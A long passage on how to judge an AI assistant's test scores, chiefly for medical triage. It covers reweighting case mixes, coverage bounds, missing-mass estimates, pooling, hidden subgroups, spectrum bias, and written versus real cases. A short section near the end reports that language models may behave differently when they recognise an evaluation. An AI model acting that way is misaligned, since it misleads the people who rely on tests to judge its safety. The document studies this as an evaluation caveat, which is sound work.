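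| Model | Emergencies | Appointments | Home | Score on the study's mix | Score on the invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 100% | 88.1% | 87.9% | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 83.3% | 81.8% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| Ant Afu (AQ) | 100% | 88.1% | 63.6% | 88.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3% | 81.0% | 51.5% | 80.7% | 63.9% |

All four scores fall, because the models were better at recognising emergencies than at telling who could safely stay at home. The models rank in the same order, but the gap between Qwen and Claude grows from 13 points to 25. The new scores are also a poor measure of danger. Claude loses 36 points on the invented mix, but only 0.3 of those points come from missed emergencies. Most of the rest come from advising an appointment when the patient could have stayed at home, which wastes time but rarely hurts anyone.

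It is therefore better to report the emergency results separately. Four of the six chatbots recognised every emergency in every run, but with only 25 emergency vignettes, the upper bound on their miss rate is still 11%, even if the vignettes were drawn at random. Cai and colleagues say some of these vignettes resembled each other. None of the ten categories is a ruptured aortic aneurysm, which doctors can mistake for a kidney stone.

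### Bounds for the kinds that are missing

Reweighting can't repair an omission like that, because there is no measured accuracy to multiply by the missing kind's share. It is still possible to work out how much damage the omission could do to the average. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split accuracy into a part for situations with enough data and a part for the rest. The same split works for kinds that are present in a test set and kinds that are absent. Let *c* be the case coverage, the share of the population of use that belongs to kinds in the set:

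accuracy in use = *c* × (accuracy on kinds present) + (1 − *c*) × (accuracy on kinds missing)

Nobody has measured accuracy on the missing kinds of case, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If the medicine company's 300 cases cover the kinds that make up 95% of use, and the assistant gets 97% of cases of those kinds right, its accuracy in use is between 0.95 × 97% = 92.2% and 92.2% + 5% = 97.2%.

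| Case coverage | Lowest possible accuracy in use | Highest possible accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 97.3% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 97.6% |

These ranges leave out sampling error. Replacing 97% with the ends of its Wilson interval, 94.4% and 98.4%, widens the range for 95% case coverage to 89.7–98.5%. The ranges also assume that the kinds of case in the test set appear in the right proportions.

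The missing kinds of case can change average accuracy by at most their share of use, which is five points if they make up 5% of it. That limit is small only because those kinds count for little in the average. Accuracy on the missing kinds themselves could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In a week with 10,000 questions, 500 would be of missing kinds, and the assistant could get all 500 right or all 500 wrong. If breastfeeding is the missing kind, a mother who asks about it can't tell from the company's test how likely the answer is to be right, even if the average is close to 97%.

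Rare kinds of case may also be more dangerous than common ones. Pal and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their measure, which multiplies each situation's share by a weight for the harm a mistake would do. A company could use such weights to decide which test cases to write next, but it would have to choose the weights itself, and it can only weight kinds it has already thought of.

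### Estimating the share of missing kinds

The bound requires a figure for case coverage, and a company can't justify using 95% just because its test set seems complete. It can estimate how much a sample has missed, but only if the sample was drawn at random from real use.

Suppose the company runs a pilot and draws 300 requests at random from the logs. Its staff sort them into kinds, such as "dose for a child" or "alcohol with an antibiotic". They find 120 kinds, of which 45 occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass, the share of use made up of kinds that the sample doesn't contain, is

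*f*₁/*n* = 45/300 = 15%

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *n* the sample size. About one request in seven would be of a kind that the 300 did not include.

It may seem odd that requests the company has seen could measure the ones it hasn't. Imagine setting aside one of the 300 requests and asking whether its kind appears among the other 299. The answer is no for exactly 45 of them. Because the draws are random, any of the 300 could equally well have come last, so 45 out of 300 is a fair estimate of how often a new request brings a new kind. In symbols, if kind *k* has share *p*ₖ, then

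expected value of *f*₁/*n* = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

expected missing mass = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ

and the two differ by at most 1/*n*.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Biologists had already worked on the same problem. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used counts of rarely caught animals to learn about species that no one had caught yet. The book warns that people easily assume unseen types don't exist, because a catalogue of observations looks complete.

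With 300 requests, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any population, however many kinds it has:

|missing mass − *f*₁/*n*| ≤ 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*) with probability at least 1 − γ

With 300 requests and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.30, so the missing mass is only guaranteed to lie between 0% and 45%. The error is usually smaller than 0.30, because the guarantee must also hold in the worst case.

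The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that sorting paraphrases into separate groups inflates *f*₁ and with it the missing mass. Dividing the kinds too coarsely has the opposite effect. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage system with a dataset of 566 scenarios, the most detailed labels for where to send a patient have a long tail of rare values. Merging these labels into broader levels hides the tail without adding any scenarios.

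In an extreme case, Pal and colleagues sorted 275 hospital admissions into kinds by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and about 95% of admissions fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Many of those diagnoses resemble each other, so a model would not necessarily fail on 95% of patients. The figure also counts only the 275 admissions, so it leaves out diagnoses that never appeared among them. For the medicine company, a useful kind groups cases where it would expect the assistant to succeed or fail for the same reasons.

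### Why the estimate fails on a written set

In a hand-written set, the number of kinds that appear exactly once depends on how many cases the writers choose to write for each kind. Suppose staff write cases for 30 situations about medicines. If they write one case for each, all 30 kinds appear once and the formula gives a missing mass of 100%. If they write ten wordings of each, no kind appears once and the formula gives 0%. The situations are the same both times, and neither result depends on what users do.

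Random generation by machine doesn't solve this. Security researchers look for faults in programs by feeding them huge numbers of machine-made inputs, a practice called *fuzzing*. *STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing by treating each behaviour of the program as a species, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) develops the same comparison. If no input has caused an error so far, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be a new species. But the bound applies only to inputs from the same generator. If the medicine company had a language model write 10,000 test questions, the estimate would show how soon that model stops producing new kinds of question, but patients may keep asking new kinds long after that point.

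The company can still use logged requests to check its written set, and the calculation is simpler than Good–Turing. It draws 300 requests at random and counts how many belong to kinds already in the set. Because the set existed before the draw, the share that matches is an ordinary proportion. If 270 match, the estimated case coverage is 90%, with a Wilson interval of 86% to 93%. The company can then use these figures in the bound above, and its staff can write new cases based on the 30 requests that didn't match.

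A company with no users yet can't do this. It might borrow questions from a pharmacy helpline, but people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a pharmacist.

### Kinds with only a few cases

Many kinds of case are present but have only five or ten examples. If the company's set has ten questions about patients with kidney disease and the assistant gets eight right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on such questions is 49% to 94%. Statisticians can narrow such intervals by *partial pooling*, which combines the score for one kind with a prediction based on the other kinds.

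Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use this formula:

estimate = [*A*/(σ² + *A*)] × own score + [σ²/(σ² + *A*)] × prediction

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the kind's own score, and *A* is the variance of the kinds' true accuracies around their predictions. When a kind has less data, σ² is larger and the prediction gets more weight in the estimate.

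For the ten kidney questions, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016. Suppose the prediction is the overall score of 97%. If kinds typically differ from it by about five points, *A* is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the estimate is 94.7%. If they typically differ by 20 points, *A* is 0.04 and the estimate is 84.9%. The estimate from the same ten answers therefore depends heavily on how similar the kinds are.

Fogliato and colleagues tested partial pooling by repeatedly taking small samples from about a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks and comparing the estimates for each topic with the scores on the full data. In tests with four small language models, partial pooling reduced the mean squared error by 30% on average compared with scoring each topic separately. Its intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

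These are averages over many topics. The method makes the estimates more accurate as a group but can make an individual one worse, and Fogliato and colleagues warn against it for anyone who cares about only some of the topics. Its intervals are likewise guaranteed 95% coverage only on average across topics. This is a serious drawback for safety, because if the assistant really is bad at kidney disease, pooling pulls its kidney score up towards the scores for easier questions. A company should therefore look at the separate scores first and treat eight out of ten as a reason to write more kidney questions.

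After a perfect score, the formula sets σ² to zero, as the normal interval does, so it gives the other kinds no weight and returns 100%. A full Bayesian model avoids this fault. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use one that pools related kinds, such as two types of programming, but keeps programming separate from law, on the grounds that failures in one reveal little about the other. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of models across languages, uses a hierarchical model partly because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial.

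When a test set has no cases of a given kind, the weight on that kind's own score is zero. If breastfeeding questions are missing, for example, the statistical model will still produce an estimate for them, but that estimate rests entirely on the assumption that they are like the other questions.

### Kinds that nobody has labelled

A test set can also contain a troublesome kind of case without anyone knowing, and medical imaging researchers came to study the problem this way. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The model scored 0.87 for pneumothorax, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without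 it.

When a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes, many of the pneumothorax patients it had missed had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, while the model was much worse at finding untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

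Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but only the ones they think of. A reviewer can look for a pattern in the mistakes, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare group. A clustering program can sort the cases by the model's internal representation of them. Clustering worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in one high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one, but on a set of bone X-rays it failed to separate the groups that mattered.

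Automatic methods have since improved. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, divided about 22,000 chest X-rays into 15 groups without using patient records. They consistently found groups where accuracy was below 60%, though it was near 90% in most groups. Dividing the same images by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, revealed no group that bad. The bad groups did not match any of the recorded attributes well, so it's harder to say what they have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes incomplete records as an obstacle to finding the groups that matter in practice.

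The medicine company has 300 cases and nine failures, which are too few for clustering. But its staff can read all nine and ask the same question the radiologist did. If four of the failures come from people asking on behalf of someone else, the company has found a kind of case it hadn't noticed in its set.

### Ways to widen case coverage

The most obvious way to find missing kinds of case is to start from a list that someone else has drawn up, such as the chapters of a drug reference book. A list shows gaps that no one would notice by reading the cases. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of triage tools, supplemented 40 vignettes about common complaints with separate simulations of rare diseases and of conditions that a doctor must not miss.

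*A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), by the data vendor Mercor, compares 29 benchmarks with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched benchmark prompts to tasks, and a task counted as covered if it had at least five matching prompts. Only 924 tasks, in 208 occupations, were covered. Computing had the best coverage, with at least one covered task in 29 of its 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage.

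The 90% figure is probably too high. Mercor left out benchmarks that only ask questions and those that leading models have mastered, and it limited how many it took from each field. It calls the results provisional and says an incomplete list of benchmarks makes the gaps look larger. The company also has a commercial interest in these gaps, since it supplies what its website calls "frontier data for frontier AI".

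Its method follows *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which mapped 43 agent benchmarks and more than 72,000 test items. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that, by a broader measure, agent benchmarks together reach 56.5% of work activities. The two figures measure different things, and a benchmark can reach an activity without testing it well.

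Official lists also have gaps. Stanford researchers interviewed workers about their daily duties and found 79 tasks in six occupations that O\*NET lacks, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*. But the interviews matched only 75% of the tasks O\*NET lists, so neither source could replace the other. Likewise, the medicine company would find breastfeeding covered in a drug reference book, but not the case of people who photograph a pill and ask what it is.

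Another method is to combine factors. With 20 groups of drugs, six kinds of patient, five types of question and four styles of writing, there are 20 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 combinations, eight times the number of cases the company has. Software testers often just include every pair of values at least once, which takes at least 120 cases here. That would catch an assistant that goes wrong whenever a patient with kidney disease asks about painkillers, but it might miss a failure that also requires the message to be in broken English. Combining factors also can't cover any that nobody listed.

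Incident reports add kinds of case that the test writers would never have imagined, but they are a poor guide to how common those cases are. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a product whose quality looked like 34% from users' feedback but was 83% after correction, since people mostly write in when something has gone wrong. Reports also leave out failures that users don't notice, such as wrong advice about a dose that doesn't make them feel worse that week.

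Finally, the company can ask several people to write cases without seeing each other's work. The overlap gives a hint of how many kinds they have all missed. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If a pharmacist and a nurse each list 40 kinds, and 30 kinds are on both lists, the pharmacist has thought of three-quarters of the nurse's kinds. If the pharmacist also thought of three-quarters of all kinds, there are about 40/0.75 = 53 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so they lack about three.

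The estimate based on the overlap between authors' lists is too optimistic if some kinds of case are hard for everyone to think of, just as some inputs were hard for the 27 separately written programs to handle. Two health professionals will both remember drug interactions, but both may forget the teenager who is asking on a dare. Authors from different backgrounds, including patients, should miss fewer of the same kinds, but the overlap can't show how many they all still miss.

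## Whether written cases are easier than real ones

A test set that includes every kind of question users ask can still give too high a score if its examples are easier than the questions users send. The medicine company's set includes "I'm on warfarin, can I take ibuprofen for my back?" A user with the same problem might type "is advil ok with my heart pills, back is killing me". The second message is harder to answer because it doesn't name the drug that makes the combination dangerous, so the assistant has to notice that the name is missing and ask for it.

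### What the author does for the model

People who write a case know the answer and choose the details with it in mind. The staff member who wrote the warfarin question named both drugs because the rule for judging the answer depends on them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see the same habit in the ChatGPT Health vignettes, which are in the first person, like a patient's message, but give exact durations and the number of times the patient used an inhaler. The researchers argue that no patient writes so precisely, and that whoever wrote the vignettes had already done the thinking that triage requires.

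Authors also tend to choose typical examples. A doctor writing a stroke case for a test set will probably describe a drooping face and slurred speech, although some strokes begin with dizziness. The choice of example can matter a great deal. ChatGPT Health handled all the textbook emergencies correctly but usually mishandled the asthma case.

Test writers rarely keep cases without an agreed answer, because nobody can score them. According to *UTBoost* (2025), a study of programming benchmarks, many tasks in the original SWE-bench described the problem too vaguely, so OpenAI had 93 software developers check the tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Scores on the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, are fairer to the models but less informative about how they handle the vague requests that programmers still send.

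All of this suggests that scores on written cases are too high. But written cases can also be harder than real ones. Some test writers write tricky questions on purpose. Also, in real use the assistant can ask which heart pills the person takes, while a test with one message and one reply ends before the person can answer.

### Spectrum bias

Medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can look better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. They thought better study design might have prevented the early optimism, and later disappointment, about the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

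Researchers now call this error *spectrum bias*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how it arises. Many diseases lie on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, with a threshold above which a person counts as ill. The test measures each person's position with some error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, someone whose true value is a distance *d* from the threshold lands on the wrong side of it with probability

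P(wrong side) = Φ(−*d*/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This comes to 2.3% for a person two standard deviations from the threshold and 31% for a person half a standard deviation away. The test's accuracy therefore depends on how many people in the study are close to the threshold. A pregnancy test would look better among visitors to an antenatal clinic, who are mostly either well into a pregnancy or not pregnant, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks.

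Borderline cases can be common. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* evaluated COVID-19 antibody tests using 856 observations from a randomly selected population group. To illustrate spectrum bias, the researchers removed the 241 observations (28%) with an intermediate result on the reference test.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also give an invented example of the consequences. A family doctor reads about a new test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic. It found a sensitivity of 97% (the share of infected people who test positive) and a specificity of 97% (the share of uninfected people who test negative). Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has a bacterial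 infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

For the size of the bias in published research, the classic source is Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They examined 184 studies with 218 evaluations of tests, and compared studies of the same test that differed in design. Their measure was the *diagnostic odds ratio*:

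DOR = [sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity/(1 − specificity)]

Studies that recruited ill people and a separate control group gave a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies that recruited ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, dividing the ratio by three lowers it from 81 to 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84%. The effect is much larger in the family doctor's example, where the ratio in the first study is about 35 times the ratio in the second.

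A written test set resembles the design with separate groups, because someone deliberately picks the emergencies and the harmless cases. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that people chosen this way often have a more clear-cut diagnosis than patients in practice. But the factor of three comes from laboratory tests, scans and similar tests, so it can't be used to correct results for language models. The bias also doesn't always inflate every measure. In one of Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, moving a test to a population with less disease lowered its sensitivity but raised its specificity.

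### Ten scenarios, with and without people

The best evidence on how ordinary users affect a chatbot's performance comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios about a patient at home. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group provided 600 responses.

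Doctors made the scenarios as clear as they could. Three physicians revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care, and four others independently listed the relevant conditions. The team also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the three models, 60 times each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the right level of care from the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
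| Model names a relevant condition from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and named relevant conditions more often.

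The drop from about 95% to below 34.5% has two parts, and only the first concerns the difficulty of the input. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts when they saw the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Those 26 points reflect what participants told the chatbot and how it responded. The rest of the drop happened after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer. It suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Both parts matter if the medicine company claims that people who use its assistant will make the right decision, but only the first matters if it claims just that the assistant's answers are right.

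The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording could also matter. Two people sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that the person who got the right advice had called it "the worst headache I've ever had". Bean told Riddle that people don't know what they should tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

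Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. For several scenarios, the models scored above 80% on the exam questions while their users scored below 20%. In the second, the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the same result, right or wrong. The medicine company therefore can't assume that a language model told to "write like a patient" will produce questions as hard as its users' own.

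The study is a limited guide to current products, because it took place between August and October 2024 and OpenAI told Riddle that it had since addressed some of the concerns. The participants were also pretending to be ill. They had a well-written description to work from, which real patients lack, but real patients can feel where it hurts and have more reason to answer carefully.

### The same programming task in two forms

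Programming offers a comparison in which the task stays the same. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) began with 718 requests that programmers had sent to coding agents and 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link or a date. 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The real requests were mostly casual, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

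The researchers took 381 benchmark tasks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the descriptions in the users' casual style. They then removed information until the mix matched the real requests. They did not change the program to be fixed or the reference solution. Each of seven models attempted every task three times in each form.

All seven models did worse on the realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.4. Scores fell more for fixing bugs (9.1 points) than for adding features (3.7 points). The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

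Kim and colleagues also tested the style of a request separately from its content. When they rewrote the descriptions casually but kept all the information, success on bugs did not change on average, and success on features fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug, the details of the user's computer and other extras made little difference. Removing the sentence about how the program should behave lowered success by 8.0 points on average. A developer who wants realistic test cases should therefore focus more on leaving out the facts that users leave out than on adding typos.

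The average of 6.4 points may not hold for the whole benchmark. The team used only the 403 of 1,229 tasks whose original descriptions contained every type of information it wanted to remove, and those descriptions contained more of this information than most. The team also didn't test the strongest models of the time, and the agents couldn't ask questions, which may be the only good response when a user doesn't say what the program should do.

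### Why the hospital figure is not the missing comparison

Neither experiment used entirely real cases, since the patients were invented and a language model rewrote the programming requests. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), a study from Greece, comes closer because it used records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital's emergency department. One of 25 doctors had assigned each patient to one of five urgency levels on arrival. Seven language models then assigned levels from the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

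Nedos and colleagues report in their abstract that DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest raw agreement with the doctors, at 61.7%. Their detailed results show 59.4% for DeepSeek, 48.0% for Claude, and between 34% and 44% for the other five models. Because there were so many patients, the margin of error on DeepSeek's figure is only about half a percentage point either way.

Scores on written cases are often much higher than scores on real ones. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the expected urgency in 77.3% of 150 responses to questions about breathing problems. The 18-point difference between this score and the one for real patients may not measure how much harder real patients are to assess.

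That subtraction would be wrong even if the models were the same. The right answer to a written case is settled in advance, whereas the Greek study judged the model against the decision a doctor made in a busy department, with the patient in the room. Suppose the doctors chose the ideal level in 80% of cases and a model in 75%, and their mistakes were unrelated. Both would choose the ideal level in only 60% of cases, and they would also agree in a few where they made the same mistake. An agreement of 59.4% therefore doesn't mean that the model was wrong in the other 40.6% of cases.

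The model also had less information. It couldn't see whether a patient was pale or struggling to speak. Vital signs were missing for some patients, though Nedos and colleagues say these were mainly people with clearly minor complaints. The team had also turned the records into standardised vignettes in English, so the inputs were not in the patients' own words. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the 9.6% of cases in which its output was invalid, and counting those as failures would lower the figure to about 54%.

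The study gives reason to doubt that a model with a high vignette score could replace a triage doctor in that hospital. To find out how much of the gap comes from case difficulty, researchers would have to test one model on both written and real cases, using the same scale and the same method of setting the right answers.

### The ChatGPT Health vignettes in four formats

If precise wording makes written cases easy, rewriting them in a patient's voice should lower the score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested this with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the plainest variant of each of the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes. A language model rewrote every vignette as a patient might put it. The rewrites were meant to keep all the facts and add none. A doctor checked them, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

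The researchers also varied the form of the answer. The original prompt required the model to pick one of the four levels of care by letter, with D for the emergency department, and did not allow it to ask questions. In the free-text formats, the model answered in its own words, and two other language models converted its advice into a letter.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
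|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Patient-style wording raised accuracy slightly when models had to choose a lettered answer and lowered it slightly when they could answer freely. Both differences from the original prompt were statistically significant, but the tests treated different models' results on the same vignette as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the tests suggest. Neither result suggests that patient-style wording greatly reduces accuracy.

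The results in the emergency column depend heavily on how answers are scored. Every under-triaged free-text answer was scored as category C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judges scored the main recommendation and ignored its conditions. When asked for a letter after the same message, the models chose D every time. A doctor who reviewed 23 answers, mostly difficult ones, considered 20 of them safe.

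In an earlier experiment by the same team, the answer format had an even larger effect. When the models had to pick a letter on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. With free text, all three recommended it in all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

Across the 17 scenarios of that experiment, patient-style messages with free-text answers scored 6.4 points higher than the exam format, the opposite of the later result. The team had concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but now says this does not hold in general. The first experiment used scenarios that language models had generated and changed several things at once, including the amount of information in some messages, while the second held the facts constant.

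Missing facts had a larger effect than wording. With the original prompt, the six models got 86.7% of vignettes with test results or vital signs right, but only 76.9% of those with symptoms alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found a bigger gap for ChatGPT Health itself, whose accuracy on vignettes with a single correct level rose from 54.6% to 77.9% when such findings were added. This fits the programming results, but the comparison is flawed because the vignettes kept the same correct answer after the measurements were removed, even though a doctor who knows less about a patient might reasonably give different advice.

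### OpenAI's objection

Both sides of the dispute over ChatGPT Health have claimed to know whether the written vignettes understate or overstate its real performance. OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study is unlike typical use and gives "a misleading reflection" of real performance. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company says it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, not for a verdict on a single message. The company told Gizmodo that the chatbot often asks those questions itself.

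Ramaswamy and colleagues argue instead that their test was conservative, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. A tool that fails when given clear, complete information is unlikely to do better with worse information.

The four-format experiment supports part of OpenAI's case. Of the free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question, which the original prompt had forbidden. A test that stops after one reply scores an opening question as if it were the final advice.

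But OpenAI's objection shows only that the 51.6% under-triage rate may not apply to real use, not that the real rate is lower. Letting the models answer freely raised measured under-triage from 16.7% to 35.4% on the original wording. The asthma patient without test results remained a problem in every format. At most a third of responses to the original prompt gave the right letter, and fewer did in the other formats, although the reviewing doctor disputed that this patient had to go to the emergency department at once. The participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did have full conversations and could answer the chatbot's questions, but most of those who began with an incomplete message never supplied the missing facts.

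That experiment used older models, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through a programming interface rather than ChatGPT Health itself. They think the most important experiment still to be run is a test with several turns, in which the patient's answers follow a fixed script. Such a test would show whether the chatbot asks the right questions, but not whether a frightened person would answer them properly.

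### Sets that keep only what models get wrong

Some written sets are harder than real use by design. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions released in early 2025, tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Low scores at its release were therefore partly due to this selection. They showed that experts could find questions those models failed, but did not measure how often the models failed the questions that experts ask. Each seed prompt in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of elementary tasks, likewise had to make a model fail at least once.

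The effect of such a filter depends on how consistent the model is. Let *x* be the model's chance of getting a question right on one attempt. If an author keeps only questions that the model has failed *k* times in a row, its expected score on a further attempt is

E[*x*(1 − *x*)*ᵏ*] / E[(1 − *x*)*ᵏ*]

where E is the average over all the questions that the author tried. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's ordinary score is 50%, and the formula reduces to 1/(*k* + 2). The same model would score 33% on questions it had failed once and 14% on questions it had failed five times.

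Suppose the company retested the medicine assistant on only the nine questions it got wrong. The assistant could get almost any score. It would score 0% if it always fails the same questions, but about 97% if it fails every question 3% of the time. Its accuracy on the full set would be the same in both cases.

Filtering also biases comparisons against the model used for it. If two equally good models fail different questions, a set made of the first one's failures will make the second look far better. Filtering also tends to keep faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Suppose staff draft 1,000 questions, 20 of them with a wrong key, and the model gets 97% of the other 980 right. It will fail about 29 sound questions and nearly all 20 faulty ones, so about two-fifths of the filtered set will be faulty, compared with 2% of the drafts.

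A filtered set is still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a new version has fixed them. If a company adds filtered questions to an ordinary test set, it should report the score on those questions separately.

### Cases that look like tests

A model may also behave differently on a written case because the case looks like a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that language models can change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation, and cite *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). A worried patient's message wouldn't have neat headings, a ban on follow-up questions or four lettered options. If a model is more careful in tests, its score will be too high, and if it treats a medical emergency as an exam puzzle, its score may be too low. The four-format experiment can't show whether this happened, because removing the exam instructions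 also changed the kind of answer the model had to give.

### Measuring the gap for one set

The medicine company can't tell from any of these studies whether its own questions are too easy or too hard, or by how much. To find out, it has to run real cases alongside the written ones. It can use the 300 logged requests it drew at random to check its case coverage, as long as it keeps the users' exact words and includes any earlier messages that the answer depends on.

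The same experts should write the rules for judging both sets, and they should mark the answers in mixed order without knowing which set a question came from. The company should weight the written cases so that each kind of question has the same share as in the logs. Otherwise a difference in the mix of questions could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

Suppose that, after weighting, the assistant gets 97% of the written questions right and 92% of the logged ones. Ignoring the small loss of precision from the weights, the standard error of the difference is

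SE = √(0.97 × 0.03/300 + 0.92 × 0.08/300) ≈ 0.0185

so the gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.6. The written set is too easy. With only 50 logged questions, the interval would run from about −3 to 13 points, and the company couldn't be sure of the direction.

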